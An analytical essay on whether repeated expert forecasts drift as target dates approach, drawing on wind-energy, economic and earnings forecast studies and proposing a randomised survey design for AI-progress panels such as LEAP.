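Wind power offers a close parallel to a repeated AI survey. In 2015, Ryan Wiser and colleagues asked 163 experts how much the cost of wind energy would fall from its 2014 level. Berkeley Lab (2016), which led the survey, reports median forecasts of a 24–30% fall by 2030 and a 35–41% fall by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm. By 2019, the cost had fallen by 28–36% on land and 28–49% at sea. These falls were larger than the experts had expected by then even in their low-cost scenario, and they had given costs only a 10% chance of falling below that scenario.

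When Wiser's team repeated the survey in 2020, 140 experts predicted that costs would fall a further 37–49% from their 2019 level by 2050. The percentage fall was similar to the one predicted in the first survey, but the costs they expected in 2050 were about half of what that survey had predicted.

Suppose onshore wind energy cost 100 units in 2014 and an expert expected that to fall 35% by 2050, to 65. By 2019 the cost was about 68. If she had kept her forecast of 65, she would have expected almost no further progress in three decades. If she had instead predicted a 37% fall from the 2019 cost, her forecast for 2050 would have dropped to 43.

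Her original forecast implied that costs would fall by about 1.2% a year, and her new one implies 1.5%. Costs had just fallen by more than 7% a year. She may have had good reason to think such rapid progress couldn't last, or she may feel that a fall of a little over a third is about right for 2050, regardless of the starting point or the time left.

We can't distinguish between these explanations using the surveys, and the researchers had also changed the list of experts and the questions. But a shorter horizon alone is a poor explanation for the lower cost estimates in the second survey, since it leaves less time for costs to fall. The experts had been badly surprised, so they had good reason to revise their estimates substantially.

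Economic forecasts provide better evidence of drift in one direction. In a 2011 paper, Jeffrey Frankel compared official growth forecasts from 33 countries with actual growth. On average, the forecasts were about 1.8 percentage points too high three years ahead, 1.1 points too high two years ahead and 0.4 points too high one year ahead. Anyone who knew this pattern could have predicted that governments would lower their forecasts as the year approached. Part of the pattern may come from the 2008 financial crisis, which hit many countries at once. Also, not every country published forecasts for all three horizons.

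Company earnings forecasts also tend to fall. In 2004, Scott Richardson, Siew Hong Teoh and Peter Wysocki reported that stock analysts often started with optimistic forecasts, then lowered them until the company could beat them. The pattern was strongest when the company or its managers were about to sell shares, which suggests that incentives matter more than the passage of time. Governments also gain from optimistic forecasts, because expected growth makes a budget look affordable. LEAP's panelists have less reason to give optimistic forecasts, because the project pays prizes for accuracy, though some of them work for companies that benefit from excitement about AI.

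Follow-ups of old Delphi studies are less informative about drift. In 1971, Japanese officials used the method to forecast when more than 600 technical developments would happen. Roughly two decades later, reviewers judged that about 28% had fully happened and another 36% partly. That suggests many of the dates were too early. But the review compared forecasts with outcomes, so it doesn't show how the original experts would have changed their dates over time.

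Tetlock's longest-running work has the same limitation. In 1988 and 1997, he asked specialists and generalists how likely countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. The results, which he and his colleagues published in 2023, showed that specialists were more accurate than the generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders, and that accuracy fell faster for borders as the horizon lengthened. This is rare evidence about forecasts looking as far ahead as those for AI in 2040, but it measures how accuracy changes with the horizon. To detect drift, Tetlock would have had to keep asking the same people about the same year.

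### Changes that only look like drift

The average estimate in repeated surveys can move steadily even if nobody's view of AI has changed. The simplest cause is drop-out. Suppose half of a panel gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other half gives it 30%. If half of the sceptics leave before the next wave, the average rises from 20% to 23%. Murphy and colleagues report that between LEAP's second and third waves, completed surveys fell by 1.7% among economists and 7.2% among policy experts. If those rates continued for ten more waves, the panel would keep 84% of its economists but only 47% of its policy experts. Weighting each field equally would correct for the imbalance between fields, but not for any tendency of sceptics within a field to leave first.

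Comparing only matched respondents prevents drop-out from affecting the measured change, but practice can still affect it. Respondents may read the questions more carefully the second time, or be less inclined to split their answers evenly among the options. A panelist who believes rapid progress has a 10% chance might first report 17% because of this pull towards equal shares. If practice weakened the pull by two-thirds, she would report 12%, although neither her belief nor the evidence had changed. Researchers can check for this by adding new panelists to each wave and comparing their answers with those of experienced ones.

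Revised baselines can cause larger jumps. LEAP's panelists saw a baseline of 2% for AI-assisted work hours, which Murphy and colleagues later replaced with 4.1%. The panelists' median forecast of 4% for 2025 looked like a doubling at the time, but it now implies no growth.

The median forecast for 2030 has also been compared with different baselines. An early LEAP summary, quoted in the Manifold prediction-market question *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, described 18% as nine times the current level, whereas the later report says roughly four times. The wind researchers also worried about baselines. Their 2015 survey supplied a starting cost that most experts accepted, so in 2020 they required everyone to enter their own.

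LEAP's researchers wrote their scenarios in 2025. A scenario that seemed extraordinary then may seem modest once AI can do half of what it describes, and panelists may raise their estimates as a result. Some increase is justified because fewer things still have to happen, but it should be small if the panelist already expected the early parts.

Suppose a scenario requires four independent developments. A panelist gives the first two a 95% chance each and the last two a 50% chance each, so the chance of all four is 0.95² × 0.5², or about 23%. When the first two have happened, her estimate should rise to only 25%. If she says 40% because the scenario now feels half complete, she is double-counting progress that her first estimate already treated as likely.

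Once AI performs a task routinely, people may instead decide that the task never required much intelligence and read the rest of the description more strictly. Asking panelists about each part of a scenario, as well as the whole, would show whether they had changed their minds about the remaining parts or about what the scenario requires.

### A survey that could isolate the effect

Researchers can't change the horizon, which is the time between the survey and the target date, without changing one of those dates. Changing the target date changes the event being forecast, and surveying later reaches people who have seen more news. Statisticians face the same problem when they try to separate the effects of age, birth year and the current year. A good design therefore needs several comparisons.

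Suppose researchers randomly assign each panelist one target date and survey the panel at the end of two consecutive years. In the first survey, one group gives a breakthrough a 10% chance by the end of the coming year, and another gives it a 28% chance within four years. If the breakthrough doesn't happen in the first year, the second group's estimate for the same date should fall to about 18 ÷ 90, or 20%. If the group says 26% instead, the extra 6 points could be due to good news about AI or to panelists failing to notice that a quarter of the time has passed.

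A third group, whose target date is only one year after the second wave, helps to separate these explanations. If panelists who give a 26% chance over the remaining three years are accounting for the length of time, they should give roughly 10% for one year, assuming a steady risk. An estimate of 10% from the third group would therefore make good news the more likely explanation, while 24% would mean that its members are barely taking the time remaining into account.

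It matters that each person sees only one date. Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's panelists about AI-assisted work in 2025, 2027 and 2030 together, and the forecasts rose with the date. People who see three dates at once know that their answers should differ, so this result doesn't show that they would take the date into account as much if they saw only one.

Asking fixed and rolling questions together adds a more direct test. In any one wave, "by the end of 2030" and "within the next four years" can refer to the same event. If researchers assign the two versions at random, both groups have the same evidence and time left, so a difference in their answers must come from the wording. In 2005, Daniel Read and colleagues found that people were more patient about delayed payments when they saw a calendar date instead of the length of the delay. If forecasters behave similarly, they may overlook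 how little time is left when they see a fixed date. Repeating both versions in later waves would show whether the difference grows as the date approaches.

Comparing each respondent's answers across waves makes small revisions easier to detect, because differences between optimists and pessimists no longer obscure them. Researchers would also need many questions on different subjects. News about AI can push every answer on one subject in the same direction, but drift caused only by the nearer date should also appear on questions where nothing has happened.

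None of the three main AI surveys can isolate the effect of a nearer date, though each has part of the design needed to do so. LEAP has asked matched respondents the same question about 2040 more than once, but everyone had the same target date. The AI Impacts surveys randomise whether people name a year or a probability, but they use mostly new samples. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 researchers over three years, but did not vary the horizon separately from the survey date.

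LEAP could test this with little extra work by dividing 250 experts between two target dates. If their answers varied about as much as they did for the rapid scenario, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 percentage points on a single question. That would be enough to show whether its experts ignore the time horizon as badly as the ordinary forecasters in Mellers's experiment did, though detecting smaller effects would take many more questions.
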